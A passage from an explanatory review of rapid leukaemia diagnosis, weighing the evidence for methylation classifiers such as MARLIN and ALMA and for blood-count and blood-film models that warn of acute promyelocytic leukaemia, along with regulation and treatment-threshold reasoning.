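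### Why subtyping takes days or weeks

A blood film and flow cytometry, which detects proteins on cells, can often show within a day that a patient has acute leukaemia and whether it is myeloid (AML) or lymphoblastic (ALL). Identifying the subtype takes longer because it depends on changes in the chromosomes and genes. To examine chromosomes under the microscope, a laboratory usually has to grow the cells and catch some of them dividing. Fluorescent probes are quicker, but each detects only the rearrangement it was designed for. Gene sequencing needs separate preparation and interpretation.

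Two international classifications of AML are in use, and De Marchi and colleagues point out that both require someone to combine all these findings. Dougherty writes in the Dana-Farber article *Rapid Epigenetic Test Could Speed Diagnostics for Acute Leukemias* that the full set of tests takes days or even weeks.

Sometimes even the full set of tests is not enough. *Multiomic Characterization of a Rare Case of Pediatric Acute Leukemia* describes a child whose doctors ordered fluorescent probes, a chromosome analysis, a DNA panel of 118 genes and an RNA panel of 117. These found many abnormalities but no clear cause of the leukaemia, so the laboratory then sequenced all of the RNA.

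Several early decisions depend on these results. AML and ALL need different chemotherapy, and patients with acute promyelocytic leukaemia need a specific drug at once. In ALL with the Philadelphia chromosome, doctors add a drug that blocks the abnormal protein the chromosome produces. Dougherty also lists BCL2, IDH and menin inhibitors, targeted drugs that suit only some patients.

The value of a three-hour answer depends on the patient. A patient with a dangerously high white cell count may need chemotherapy that night, while a stable patient can often wait a few days. American regulators first approved menin inhibitors for leukaemia that had returned or resisted treatment, so learning the subtype on the first day would not by itself have given a newly diagnosed patient access to these drugs outside a trial.

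### The 38 classes

Steinicke, Benfatto and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Epigenomic Classification of Acute Leukemia*, started with more than 2,500 leukaemia and control samples from 11 public datasets, covering adults and children. The team grouped the samples by methylation alone and then looked up which known subtypes each group contained. Benfatto, in *Epigenomic classification of acute leukemia*, a 2025 talk, gives the final figures as 2,540 samples and 38 classes. There are 21 classes of AML, 11 of B-cell ALL, 5 of T-cell ALL and 1 of leukaemia that does not fit clearly into either branch. (The 2024 total was 43, apparently because it included classes of control samples.)

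Many classes correspond to a single genetic subtype, such as promyelocytic leukaemia, but nine of the AML classes cut across the usual genetic subtypes and share high activity in the HOX genes, which help control how blood cells develop. This could matter for treatment because menin helps some leukaemias keep their HOX genes switched on. Evan Chen, a haematologist on the team, told Dougherty that methylation might act as a "catch-all" for patients who could benefit from a targeted drug but whom doctors would otherwise miss. That remains a hope, since belonging to a HOX class does not prove that a patient will respond.

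The team then trained a neural network to place new samples in these classes. In cross-validation, which tests a model on samples held back from training, the network's median F1 score was 0.91. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a model finds most members of a class and rarely puts other samples in it. The network also performed well with only 3% of the input data, which makes an early answer from a nanopore sequencer possible.

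But the classes came from the same data, so the F1 score shows only that the network can reproduce the team's own grouping. To learn how often MARLIN's diagnoses are right, the team had to compare them with the hospital's.

### Three disagreements in 19 patients

Steinicke and colleagues sequenced stored samples from 19 patients, reading each genome about three times. MARLIN produced a high-confidence classification for 18 of the patients and matched the conventional diagnosis in 15.

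The team reviewed the three disagreements. In one, they changed the diagnosis to leukaemia with a hidden rearrangement of the DUX4 gene, as MARLIN had indicated. Standard chromosome tests often miss this rearrangement. In another, they changed the diagnosis to AML with a mutation in the CEBPA gene, which also matched MARLIN's result. They did not adopt MARLIN's result in the third case, the only one that looks like a model error.

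DUX4 rearrangements and many CEBPA mutations tend to go with a better outlook, so without these corrections a doctor might have recommended harsher treatment than the patient needed.

The 19 patients can yield quite different accuracy figures:

| Method of scoring | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Original diagnosis, all patients | 15 of 19 (79%) |
| Original diagnosis, confident answers only | 15 of 18 (83%) |
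| Diagnosis after review, all patients | 17 of 19 (89%) |
| Diagnosis after review, confident answers only | 17 of 18 (94%) |

Benfatto later reported agreement in 18 of 19 stored cases (95%), including 7 in which MARLIN refined the diagnosis. These appear to be the same patients. If so, either the remaining disagreement or the unanswered case was later counted as an agreement, perhaps because the team revised the model or accepted a broader match. The 2024 results also included the figure 18 of 19, but there it counted confident answers rather than agreements.

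Refined diagnoses are particularly hard to score. If the hospital diagnoses AML with a certain mutation and MARLIN places the sample in one of several HOX classes compatible with that diagnosis, the two agree, but the hospital's diagnosis cannot confirm which of those classes is correct.

### When the reference diagnosis is wrong or missing

It would be unfair to count the DUX4 case as an error by MARLIN if the patient had the rearrangement. A separate test that found the rearrangement would show that the original diagnosis was incomplete. But if reviewers changed a diagnosis mainly because the methylation pattern looked convincing, they would be checking the classifier's answer against the same evidence it used.

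Reviewing only the disagreements introduces another bias, because it can only raise the classifier's score. Each review can turn an apparent error into a success, but nobody rechecks the cases where the classifier and the hospital agree, and some of those may be wrong too. A fairer study would first publish how often the classifier agreed with the original diagnosis. Reviewers would then re-examine the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements, without knowing which diagnosis came from the classifier.

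Some patients have no reference diagnosis of their subtype. *DNA methylation-based subtype prediction for pediatric acute lymphoblastic leukemia*, a 2015 study of an earlier classifier, included 756 children, of whom 546 had an established subtype from conventional tests. Among the other 210 children, 105 had unusual abnormalities, 87 had normal chromosomes and negative results on the targeted tests, and 18 had a failed chromosome analysis. Newer sequencing methods could now identify the subtype in some of these children. Still, such patients might gain most from another kind of test, and a study that scores only cases with an established subtype leaves them out.

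The categories are also still changing. In July 2026, Technology Networks' *Epigenetic Mapping Reveals 16 Subgroups of Acute Myeloid Leukemia* described a study of 1,563 patients in Sweden and Japan that grouped AML by which parts of the DNA were accessible in the cell. In some cases these groups were more closely related to survival than current classifications are. The researchers present them as a supplement to genetic diagnosis. MARLIN divides AML into 21 classes using a different measurement, so the two systems' results could differ without either being wrong.

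### The Acute Leukemia Methylome Atlas

A group led from the University of Florida avoided part of this problem by training its classifier on official diagnoses. *Epigenomic diagnosis and prognosis of Acute Myeloid Leukemia* (Marchi, Shastri and colleagues, 2025) describes the Acute Leukemia Methylome Atlas (ALMA), built from 3,314 patient samples. The group's software reduces methylation at 331,556 sites to five numbers for each sample. A second, decision-tree model uses these to choose among 27 World Health Organization subtypes and a category for samples without leukaemia. It gives no confident answer if its score is below 50%.

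This makes ALMA's answers easier to compare with a hospital's, but the model may learn any mistakes in the diagnoses it was trained on. ALMA matched the official subtype in about 88% of 180 patients from separate studies. Agreement was 98% in 48 patients with one common genetic subtype, but 70% in 10 patients with CEBPA-mutated AML. The diagnoses that reviewers corrected in Boston included a CEBPA diagnosis, so some of ALMA's apparent errors might be errors in the reference.

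The group then sequenced 20 fresh or stored specimens from 17 patients with a nanopore device. Marchi and colleagues discuss four patients whom ALMA misclassified, and here the mistakes were clearly the model's:

- Two were young children with Down syndrome whose AML the model assigned to a subtype with a NUP98 fusion. The training data contained no leukaemia from patients with Down syndrome.
- Another young child had a rare fusion of the genes FUS and ERG, and the model chose a mixed leukaemia instead. Only five public methylation samples of the correct subtype existed.
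- A man whose leukaemia had returned had a rearrangement of the KMT2A gene, but the model chose AML with mutated NPM1. Most of its KMT2A training samples came from children, and only 5% of the cells in his marrow sample were blasts.

For two other patients, the model gave two possible subtypes, one of which was correct. If a study accepted only a single answer, these cases would also count as errors, making six out of 17.

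A doctor would probably have caught the errors in the children with Down syndrome. Doctors usually know about the syndrome before the leukaemia appears and often give these children gentler chemotherapy, whereas a NUP98 fusion tends to indicate a dangerous disease. The sequencing data could also have corrected the model's errors. In all four patients, the DNA sequence from the same run showed the true fusion or the extra chromosome 21, and in the two children with Down syndrome it showed no NUP98 fusion.

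ALMA is slower than MARLIN, however. Preparing a specimen took two hours, and reading and aligning the DNA mostly took up to 48 more.

### Adding the genes to MARLIN

The Boston team has since tried to get both kinds of evidence from one test. *Rapid diagnosis of acute leukemia with integrated epigenomic and genomic profiling*, a 2026 talk by Capilla-Guerra, describes a run in which 90% of the sequencer's pores target 264 regions of the genome that matter in leukaemia. At these pores, the device reads the start of each DNA strand and ejects the strand if it comes from outside those regions. The other 10% of the pores accept any DNA and supply the data for MARLIN.

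On 20 stored samples, the method found all 54 mutations and all 10 defining gene fusions that standard tests had reported, along with 21 of 24 larger chromosome changes. MARLIN's answer matched the standard diagnosis in all 20. The team also tested five new patients as their samples arrived. All five received a correct methylation result in under four hours and a correct genetic result in about 24 hours.

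These are the best results for MARLIN so far, but 25 correct answers are too few to rule out an error rate of one in ten. The team also chose the stored samples to cover a range of leukaemias, so they may not reflect the usual mix of patients at a hospital. None of these studies compared haematologists' decisions with and without MARLIN, so its effect on those decisions is unknown.

The genetic result could correct the kind of mistake that ALMA made, but it comes about 20 hours after the methylation result. Until then, the doctor has only a probable subtype.

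### Running a classifier alongside care

Hospitals often test a new classifier in a silent, or shadow, trial. The classifier analyses real patients' samples as they arrive, but the treating doctors do not see its answers, so a wrong answer cannot harm anyone. Researchers later compare the answers with the final diagnosis. Unlike a test on stored samples, the trial also shows how often samples fail and how long results take on an ordinary working day.

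Dana-Farber's arrangement is similar but not fully silent. As soon as Chen suspected acute leukaemia in a patient who had agreed to take part, he sent a biopsy to the laboratory of Gabriel Griffin, a pathologist and another of MARLIN's developers. Griffin returned MARLIN's result to Chen within three hours on average. The team compared it with the standard results when those arrived days or weeks later. Dougherty reports that the two matched in "the majority of cases", which could mean anything from just over half to nearly all.

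The reported times also start from different points. In Steinicke and colleagues' first two live cases, MARLIN took less than two hours after the laboratory received the sample. Dana-Farber reports two hours from the biopsy in one place and two hours from receipt of the biopsy in another. If a sample comes from another hospital, transport could take longer than the test.

Because Chen treats patients and receives the result, he might order a particular gene test after seeing MARLIN's answer. That could be good for the patient, but the final diagnosis would no longer be independent of the classifier. Sturgeon's developers avoided this by withholding nearly all their live results. In Boston, the researchers could have the doctor write down a provisional diagnosis, the tests to order and the planned treatment before opening MARLIN's result. They could then see whether the result would have changed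 the plan, and whether the change would have been an improvement.

Dougherty wrote in July 2026 that MARLIN was not yet ready to guide treatment. The team had expanded its study to more patients, and Griffin was working to turn MARLIN into a certified laboratory test whose results could go into the medical record. A BioTechniques webinar notice, *Rapid epigenomic classification of acute leukemia*, also describes MARLIN as a tool for research use only.

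### What an American laboratory must do first

The main federal rules come from the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA). Any laboratory, including a research laboratory, needs a CLIA certificate if it reports an individual patient's result for diagnosis or treatment. The certificate belongs to the laboratory rather than to individual tests, and the laboratory must validate each test it has designed.

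For such a test, the laboratory has to establish these things before it reports any patient's result:

- **Accuracy:** how closely the results match an accepted reference. For MARLIN, this raises the question of which diagnosis to use when the standard one is in doubt.
- **Precision:** whether the same sample gets the same class on another day, with another operator or on another sequencer.
- **Analytical sensitivity:** how few leukaemic cells, and how little sequencing, still give a reliable answer.
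- **Analytical specificity:** whether other substances or conditions, such as marrow recovering from chemotherapy, can mislead the test.
- **Reportable range and normal values:** for a classifier, this would mean deciding which classes and scores the laboratory will report and what a sample without leukaemia should look like.

The rules set no minimum number of patients and do not require proof that the result helps anyone, such as evidence that patients live longer or that doctors make better decisions. A laboratory that retrained the network would have to check its performance again.

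The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medical devices, tried to add a second layer of control. For decades it had claimed authority over tests that laboratories design and perform themselves but had mostly chosen not to use it. In May 2024 it issued a rule to phase out this exemption over four years. Two laboratory associations and other plaintiffs sued, and on 31 March 2025 a federal court in Texas struck the rule down, holding that such tests are professional services, not devices. The FDA withdrew the rule that September.

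Because of that ruling, Dana-Farber could offer MARLIN in its own certified laboratory without first seeking FDA approval. The FDA would still regulate MARLIN if a company sold it to other hospitals as a test kit, because kits are devices. The ruling leaves the laboratory's director with much of the judgement about whether MARLIN is good enough, and in a cancer centre the director may work closely with its inventors.

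### When treatment cannot wait

A doctor may have to start a patient's chemotherapy tonight knowing MARLIN's result but with no validated test to support it. Ignoring the result may withhold something useful from the patient, but acting on it means choosing treatment by a test whose error rate nobody knows well. Acting on it without entering it in the medical record also creates an accountability problem, because the doctor taking over the next morning would find an unexplained change of treatment.

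Doctors can often use the result to decide which validated test to run first. If MARLIN predicts a particular gene fusion, the laboratory can check for it with a fluorescent probe or a targeted genetic test, perhaps within a day. If the prediction is wrong, the laboratory has run one extra test. In the first 19 patients, reviewers agreed with MARLIN in two of the three disagreements, which is a good reason to recheck a disputed diagnosis but far too little evidence for changing a drug.

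This does not help when the doctor must decide before the confirmation arrives. The risk then depends on what the result would lead the doctor to do. A DUX4 result might eventually justify gentler treatment, but doctors usually make that decision after the first round of chemotherapy, so they can wait for confirmation. A result that contradicts flow cytometry about whether the leukaemia is myeloid or lymphoblastic is harder to handle, because it affects the first round. Steinicke and colleagues found a few genetic subtypes that each formed its own class even though the patients' cells carried different surface proteins. In those patients the two methods may really disagree, and a doctor would have little reason to set aside flow cytometry, the validated method, on the first night.

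The researchers and the hospital can settle some of this in advance by stating in the study's protocol and consent form who will see the result, whether patients will be told, and which findings require an urgent confirmatory test. Promyelocytic leukaemia would be one of those findings. Doctors already treat it on suspicion, so even an unvalidated warning could justify starting the drug while a validated test is under way.

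## Acute promyelocytic leukaemia: warning of it before genetic confirmation

Acute promyelocytic leukaemia (APL) can kill within days of diagnosis, yet more than 90% of patients who survive the first month or so go into long-term remission. Guidelines recommend that doctors start the main drug, all-trans retinoic acid (ATRA), as soon as they suspect the disease, before a genetic test confirms it. A classifier could help by prompting doctors to suspect APL sooner. Researchers have built several that use routine blood tests or blood films, but none of their studies shows that patients get ATRA faster as a result.

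### Why patients die early

In APL, chromosomes 15 and 17 exchange pieces, which joins two genes called PML and RARA. The resulting protein stops white blood cells from maturing, so abnormal promyelocytes, an early form of these cells, build up. The promyelocytes set off clotting throughout the body, which uses up platelets and fibrinogen, the protein that forms clots. The promyelocytes also speed up the breakdown of clots. The patient may then bleed into the brain or lungs.

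ATRA, a relative of vitamin A, breaks down the abnormal protein and lets the cells mature. In *Predictors of Early Death in Acute Promyelocytic Leukemia*, Infante (2025) reports that the clotting disorder resolved in a median of 4 days with ATRA, compared with 7 days with chemotherapy alone. Because the disorder still takes days to resolve with ATRA, patients also need transfusions of platelets and fibrinogen.

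Researchers usually define early death as death within 30 days of diagnosis. In the larger studies that Infante reviews, the rate ranged from 3% to 15% in clinical trials and from 3.7% to 32% in ordinary practice. Trials tend to have lower rates because they leave out patients who die before they can enrol or who are too ill to consent. In a Swedish registry, 29% of patients died early, and about a third of those never received ATRA. In several other studies, 2.5% to 9% of patients died before treatment.

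Deaths in the first week have been harder to prevent than later ones. In Shanghai, early deaths fell from 20.2% in 1990–2002 to 7.0% in 2013–2020, but the fall in deaths within seven days, from 6.1% to 3.6%, was not significant. California's seven-day death rate did improve, from 19.8% in 1999–2002 to 13.7% in 2011–2014, according to another review, *The Coagulopathy of Acute Promyelocytic Leukemia*. Bleeding in the brain was the leading cause of early death in both periods.

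### Starting ATRA on suspicion

A laboratory confirms APL by finding the exchanged chromosomes or the joined genes. The test can be quick, but the disease is rare, so some laboratories run the test in weekly batches or send samples elsewhere, and the result can take days.

Infante lists three things to do at once when a doctor suspects APL: start ATRA, give blood products and send the genetic test. *Newly Diagnosed Acute Promyelocytic Leukemia*, a 2011 guide, already called immediate ATRA the "first golden rule" and added that doctors can stop the drug if the test is negative.

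Several studies support the rule. *Risk stratification for early mortality in newly diagnosed acute promyelocytic leukemia* followed 313 patients, of whom 13.1% died early. The risk of early death was higher among those who received ATRA more than 24 hours after first presenting. Altman, Rademaker and colleagues, in *Administration of ATRA to newly diagnosed patients with acute promyelocytic leukemia*, also link delayed ATRA to early death from bleeding.

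This evidence is observational, because nobody could ethically assign patients to wait, and it can mislead in either direction. A patient who arrives with a massive brain haemorrhage may die before receiving ATRA, which could not have worked in time anyway. Such cases make delay look more harmful than it is. But doctors also tend to treat the sickest patients fastest, which makes delay look harmless. The review *Acute promyelocytic leukemia* describes a study that found no significant effect of delay, but the patients who waited were less ill to begin with.

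The same review cites a finding that, in one group of patients, doctors ordered ATRA on the day they first suspected APL in only 31% of cases. Delays after suspicion matter for any warning system, because a classifier can prompt a doctor to suspect APL but cannot order the drug or make sure that the pharmacy has it.

### Round-the-clock expert advice

An American programme tackled the problem by offering doctors telephone advice from colleagues experienced in APL. It grew out of one hospital in Georgia, where two such doctors took over the care of every patient with the disease. According to the National Cancer Institute, early deaths almost disappeared among the next ten patients. The two doctors then offered to help other hospitals in the region by telephone.

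*Academic Community Partnership in Acute Promyelocytic Leukemia and Early Mortality* (Jillella, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach in 201 patients at 43 centres. Seven experts were available day and night. They agreed a treatment plan with the local doctor, sent about 15 suggestions tailored to the patient, and stayed in touch through the first phase of treatment. Six patients (3.0%) died within a month, compared with the 30% the researchers had expected. The death rate was 2.2% in community hospitals and 4.8% in the experts' own centres.

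The true benefit was probably smaller than a drop from 30% to 3%. The trial had no control group, because the researchers feared that patients in one would die preventable deaths, and 30% is a high figure to compare against. *Risk factors associated with early death, disease relapse and second primary malignancies* reports early deaths in 5.2% of 174 patients in ordinary care.

The trial also required a confirmed diagnosis. A patient who died on the first night, before the test came back or anyone called an expert, might never have entered it. All six early deaths were from differentiation syndrome, an inflammatory reaction to the treatment, and none were from bleeding. Jillella and colleagues think aggressive use of platelets and fibrinogen in American hospitals has reduced deaths from bleeding. But the same pattern would appear if the trial had missed patients with the earliest fatal bleeds.

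Still, the programme addressed a lack of experience. The United States has about 1,500 new cases a year and 17,500 medical oncologists, so an average oncologist would see roughly one case a decade. But a doctor calls the experts only after suspecting APL. A classifier would be most useful before that call, when a patient arrives with bruises and an abnormal blood count and nobody on duty has seen the disease.

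### The treatment threshold

How likely does APL have to be before a doctor should give ATRA? Let *p* be the probability that the patient has APL, *B* the benefit of starting ATRA now if they do, and *H* the harm of giving ATRA if they don't.

Treatment now brings an expected benefit of *p* × *B* and an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *H*. It is worthwhile when the benefit is larger:

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *H*

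Adding *p* × *H* to both sides gives *p* × (*H* + *B*) > *H*, so the doctor should treat when

*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*)

Suppose needless ATRA does 1 unit of harm and early ATRA brings 20 units of benefit to a patient with APL. The threshold for starting treatment is then a 1/21, or about 5%, probability of APL. At a probability of 10%, treatment brings an expected benefit of 2 units and an expected harm of 0.9, so the doctor should start it. At 3%, the expected benefit is 0.6 and the expected harm 0.97, so the doctor should hold off.

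| Benefit of early ATRA, if needless ATRA does 1 unit of harm | Treat when the probability of APL exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 17% |
| 20 | 5% |
| 100 | 1% |

The value of 20 is only an illustration, since the evidence on delay is too weak to measure *B* well, but the ratio is probably high. *Acute Promyelocytic Leukemia*, a review of the disease's biology and treatment, states that ATRA does no harm in treating other subtypes of AML, and a doctor can stop it after a few doses. *H* is larger for some patients, such as a woman in early pregnancy, because ATRA can cause birth defects.

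*B* is the benefit of starting now rather than when the next reliable result arrives, so it is larger in a hospital that waits three days for the genetic test than in one that waits three hours. A rapid test such as MARLIN could therefore raise the threshold, if it proves reliable enough to wait for.

The final diagnosis needs a much higher threshold because acting on it commits the patient to weeks of ATRA and arsenic trioxide, the usual combination for lower-risk APL. If the patient has another leukaemia, this may mean withholding the chemotherapy they need. Once ATRA has started, waiting for the genetic result often does little harm. If a wrong commitment does 20 units of harm and making a correct one a day earlier brings 1 unit of benefit, the threshold is 20/21, or about 95%.

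A classifier that gives an answer only when its confidence is at least 95% or 99% may therefore suit the final diagnosis. Such a threshold would make sense for the first dose of ATRA only if the harm of needless treatment far outweighed the benefit of early treatment.

### AIPL: eight routine blood values

AIPL is a classifier that distinguishes APL from other forms of AML. A team at Lyon University Hospital built it from the records of 222 patients, about a third of whom had APL. It uses the patient's age, white cell count, neutrophil count, lymphocyte percentage, two red cell measurements, fibrinogen level and prothrombin time, which shows how quickly the blood clots.

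The team then tested AIPL on 415 patients, 365 from the records of three other hospitals and 50 enrolled at Lyon as they were diagnosed. Its AUC was 0.96. The developers also reported its accuracy at different confidence levels for both "APL" and "not APL" answers.

| Confidence in the answer | Patients | Correct answers | APL missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 99% | 244 | 243 | 1 | 0 |
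| 85% to 99% | 114 | 97 | 7 | 10 |
| Below 85% | 57 | 39 | 8 | 10 |

The developers suggest relying on AIPL only when its confidence is above 99%. At that threshold it made one error in 244 patients, but it would leave the other 171 (41%) without an answer. Doctors would often get no answer in the cases where they most need help. The test included 16 patients with the microgranular variant of APL, which is hard to recognise under the microscope, and only six of them had a confident answer.

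Removing the confidence threshold would not solve the problem if doctors took "not APL" as reassurance. AIPL classified 308 of the 415 patients as "not APL", and 16 of those 308 had APL, a false omission rate of 5.2%. That is slightly above the illustrative treatment threshold, so doctors would still have a reason to give ATRA after a typical "not APL" result. The rate would be lower where APL is less common. A quarter of the patients in this test had APL, compared with the usual 5% to 10% of patients with AML.

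AIPL's confidence scores may also need recalibrating. When its confidence was between 85% and 99%, it was right 85% of the time, which is the bottom of that range, so it was overconfident. A doctor could not safely read a 95% score for "not APL" as a 5% chance of the disease.

AIPL runs on a web page. After finding immature myeloid cells on a blood film, the user enters the eight values and gets an answer immediately, at any time of day. A doctor can then order ATRA at once, but a laboratory scientist has to call a doctor first. AIPL cannot flag a patient whose film nobody has examined.

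### The international test in 20 centres

A later French model also uses platelets, monocytes and an enzyme that leaks from damaged cells. It sorts patients into APL, other AML and acute lymphoblastic leukaemia. Turki, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested it on past records from 6,206 patients, including 4,460 adults (*International testing and refinement of AI algorithms predicting acute leukemia subtypes*).

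The model performed best with a confidence threshold that left most patients without an answer. Removing that threshold would give a hospital an answer for every patient, with a fairly small drop in the AUC for APL, from 0.98 to 0.92. But an AUC summarises performance across all decision thresholds, so neither figure shows how many patients with APL the model would catch at a decision threshold of 5%.

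The original threshold for APL was 0.749. Using it to decide when to start ATRA would make sense only if needless treatment did about three times as much harm as early treatment did good, since 3/(3 + 1) is 0.75.

Performance also varied widely between hospitals. The AUC for APL was 0.98 in Salamanca, 0.93 in Suzhou and 0.63 in Antananarivo, not much better than guessing. The Antananarivo hospital had no clotting results, including the fibrinogen level, which was the model's most useful input. Several other hospitals in poorer countries told the researchers that they skip clotting tests because of the cost. The model may therefore lack its most useful input in the hospitals it is meant for, those without specialists. Turki and colleagues want clotting tests to be standard for every patient with suspected leukaemia, which could help doctors recognise APL even without the model.

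The researchers tried another way of deciding when the model should answer. They set aside patients whose blood results looked unlike those on which the model had been confident. In a test on patients below a confidence of 0.9, this filter removed 55% of the wrong predictions and 24% of the correct ones. (The AUC of 0.84 for AML that De Marchi and colleagues give as the result without a threshold comes from this filtered test. For all adults without either safeguard, it was 0.82.)

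Sensitivity for APL rose by about 27% after filtering, but it was calculated only on the patients who remained. If the filter removed a patient whose APL the model had missed, that patient no longer counted as a missed case, so measured sensitivity would rise without bringing the patient any closer to receiving ATRA.

No treating doctor saw the model's output in this study. In practice, an emergency doctor could see it as soon as the blood count and clotting results were ready, and act on it before a haematologist arrived. But nearly all the patients in the test had leukaemia. When the researchers added patients with other conditions, the filter excluded 88% of those with high white cell counts and 78% of those with low counts, and the rest could have caused false alarms.

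*Multicenter validation of an explainable machine-learning model for APL, AMoL, and ALL* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer model tested on 9,398 patients, all with a confirmed diagnosis of APL, acute monocytic leukaemia or acute lymphoblastic leukaemia. The study therefore cannot show how the model would perform in patients with other kinds of AML or with no leukaemia.

### The cost of abstention in an emergency

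Suppose doctors put the chance of APL at 10% in each of 1,000 patients, so 100 have the disease. A classifier gives no answer for 800 patients and answers correctly for the other 200, of whom 20 have APL. The table again uses 20 units of benefit for early ATRA and 1 unit of harm for needless ATRA.

| Who gets ATRA at once | Patients with APL treated | Patients treated needlessly | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
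| Only those the classifier identifies as having APL | 20 | 0 | 400 |
| Everyone | 100 | 900 | 1,100 |
| Everyone except those it clears | 100 | 720 | 1,280 |

Even a classifier that is always right would do harm if doctors waited for it to identify APL before giving ATRA. Ignoring it and treating everyone would be better. It helps only if doctors keep treating on suspicion and withhold ATRA from the 180 patients in whom it rules out APL.

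In this example, the doctors already suspect APL strongly enough to treat, so the classifier only spares some patients a few doses. It could help much more when doctors think a patient has a 1% chance of APL, or have not considered APL at all. If a warning raises the probability above 5%, the patient gets ATRA sooner. Such warnings can be worth acting on even if most of them are wrong.

The main danger is false reassurance. A doctor who would have given ATRA on suspicion may wait after seeing "not APL" or no warning. To avoid this, a hospital could show staff only the warnings and label an abstention "not assessed, treat on clinical suspicion". Some patients would then get a few doses they could have been spared, but this matters little if needless ATRA does little harm.

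### The Johns Hopkins blood film model

Researchers at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore built a neural network to identify possible APL from photographs of blood cells. A microscope system called CellaVision photographs up to 200 white cells from each blood film. The network scores every cell and averages the scores to estimate the chance that the patient has APL.

In *Deep learning for diagnosis of acute promyelocytic leukemia*, Sidhom, Siddarthan and colleagues (2021) trained a deep learning model on 82 patients, 22 with APL and 60 with other AML. They tested it on 24 patients who came to the hospital from 2019 onwards, 12 in each group. The AUC was 0.861, according to their earlier conference abstract, *Deep Learning for Distinguishing Morphological Features of Acute Promyelocytic Leukemia* (2020). The proportion of promyelocytes alone gave an AUC of 0.611.

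Every patient in the training data from before 2018 had APL, and the dye on blood films changes colour slightly as it ages, so the model could have learned to recognise old slides rather than the disease. The researchers tried to prevent this by adding blurred images as a third category, which was meant to make the model rely on the shape of the cells instead of their colour. The test results give some reassurance, because both groups in the test came from the same recent period.

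Ten haematologists, oncologists and pathologists examined the same 24 sets of images. The model did as well as or better than nine of them. But each group had only 12 patients, so one more missed case would lower sensitivity by eight percentage points, and the ranking could easily change in a larger test.

The clinicians also saw only the cells, whereas at work they would know about the patient's bleeding and fibrinogen level. The researchers asked them for a diagnosis, not whether they would start ATRA. A haematologist who thought APL was 30% likely could answer "not APL" in this test and still order the drug on the ward. The comparison therefore measures how well each side recognises the disease from images, but not who would treat more patients correctly.

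Sidhom and colleagues left the comparison of clinicians with and without the model to future work, so their study cannot show complementarity. (LEAP, a trial on bone marrow slides, looked at how pathologists respond to a model's advice.)

In routine use, the laboratory would probably see the warning first, soon after CellaVision had photographed the film. That could be within hours of the patient's arrival, but only if someone is there to prepare the film. The model also performed worse when it had few cells to examine, which is a problem for APL because many patients arrive with a low white cell count.

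### The MC-100i blood film analyser

The MC-100i, an analyser made by the Chinese company Mindray, photographs blood cells and sorts white cells into types. One type is the abnormal promyelocyte, a category Mindray offers for research use only. *Artificial intelligence-assisted early screening of acute promyelocytic leukaemia in blood smears* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of the analyser on 192 patients who came to the emergency department of a hospital in Guangzhou with bleeding. Of these, 46 had APL, 96 had other blood cancers and 50 had bleeding disorders with normal white cells.

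The researchers counted a result as a warning if the analyser found any abnormal promyelocytes. It flagged all 46 patients with APL and 2 of the 146 without it, giving a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 98.6%. The study's abstract instead gives 95.8% and 100%, which are the positive and negative predictive values, since 46 of the 48 warnings and all 144 negative results were correct.

The analyser recognised only 63% of the abnormal promyelocytes, but it could still flag every patient because one recognised cell was enough. If it recognises each cell independently, it would miss all ten abnormal cells in about one in 20,000 such samples. But at least one patient had as few as 1% abnormal promyelocytes, and with only two such cells among 200, it would miss both about 14% of the time. Even a classifier that misses 5% of patients would have about a one-in-eleven chance of catching all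 46.

The share of patients with APL was unusually high, at 24%. If only 1 in 100 patients tested had the disease and the analyser performed equally well, then in 1,000 patients it would flag all 10 with APL and about 14 others. In that case 42% of its warnings would be right, which is far above a treatment threshold of 5%.

A laboratory technologist sees the MC-100i's result first and can correct it cell by cell. In the study, the reviewed results contained no false alarms. The technologist cannot prescribe ATRA and must reach a doctor who can. If the analyser flags a film at 2 a.m. and nobody reviews it until 8 a.m., the warning is delayed by six hours. A hospital that installs such a system needs to decide who receives the warning at night and whether that person should call the ward before finishing the review. Zhang and colleagues argue that a single abnormal promyelocyte is reason enough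 to suspect APL and give ATRA.

The study also found that a technologist with three years' experience finished faster with the analyser than an expert did with a microscope. But the study's definitions suggest that the analyser classified 100 cells while the expert counted 200, which would explain at least part of the difference. One of the researchers works for Mindray. The study included no patients with the rarer genetic variants of APL.

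*Deep Learning Identifies Abnormal Promyelocytes in Peripheral Blood Based on Morphological Analysis* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes another model that searches blood films for these cells one by one.

### Whether a warning brings treatment forward

None of these studies compared the time to the first dose of ATRA, or deaths, with and without AI. Zhang and colleagues collected their samples as patients arrived, but they studied the analyser's accuracy and speed, not what doctors did with its results. De Marchi and colleagues found no AI model for AML that had been evaluated prospectively in clinical use. Their search ran to April 2026 and was not exhaustive, so they may have missed a small study.

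Turki and colleagues call for trials of whether faster diagnosis reduces early deaths, especially in poorer countries. Such a trial would be difficult because APL is rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in early deaths from 10% to 5%, researchers would need about 430 patients with APL in each group. Jillella and colleagues took four years to enrol about 200 patients at 43 centres. At that rate, enrolling enough patients for the trial would take about 17 years.

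The time to the first dose of ATRA would be easier to study. Hospitals could introduce the warning on different dates and record when the blood count was ready, when the warning appeared, when someone read it, when a doctor ordered ATRA and when the patient received it. They would need to include every patient later found to have APL, even those who died before the genetic result. These times would show where the delays occur. If most of the delay comes after the doctor suspects APL, telephone access to an expert and a supply of ATRA in the emergency department may help more than a better classifier.

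## How pathologists respond to a model's advice, and to time pressure

Most studies of classifiers for brain tumours and leukaemia keep the model's answers from the clinicians, so they cannot show how experts respond to a wrong one. A group in Germany studied this directly by asking 28 pathology experts to estimate how much of an image was tumour, first alone and then with an AI's help. The experts were more accurate on average with the AI, but they also abandoned some correct judgements. A trial at Harvard has since tested pathologists and haematologists on slides of possible acute promyelocytic leukaemia (APL), but its results seem to be unpublished.

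### Estimating the share of tumour cells

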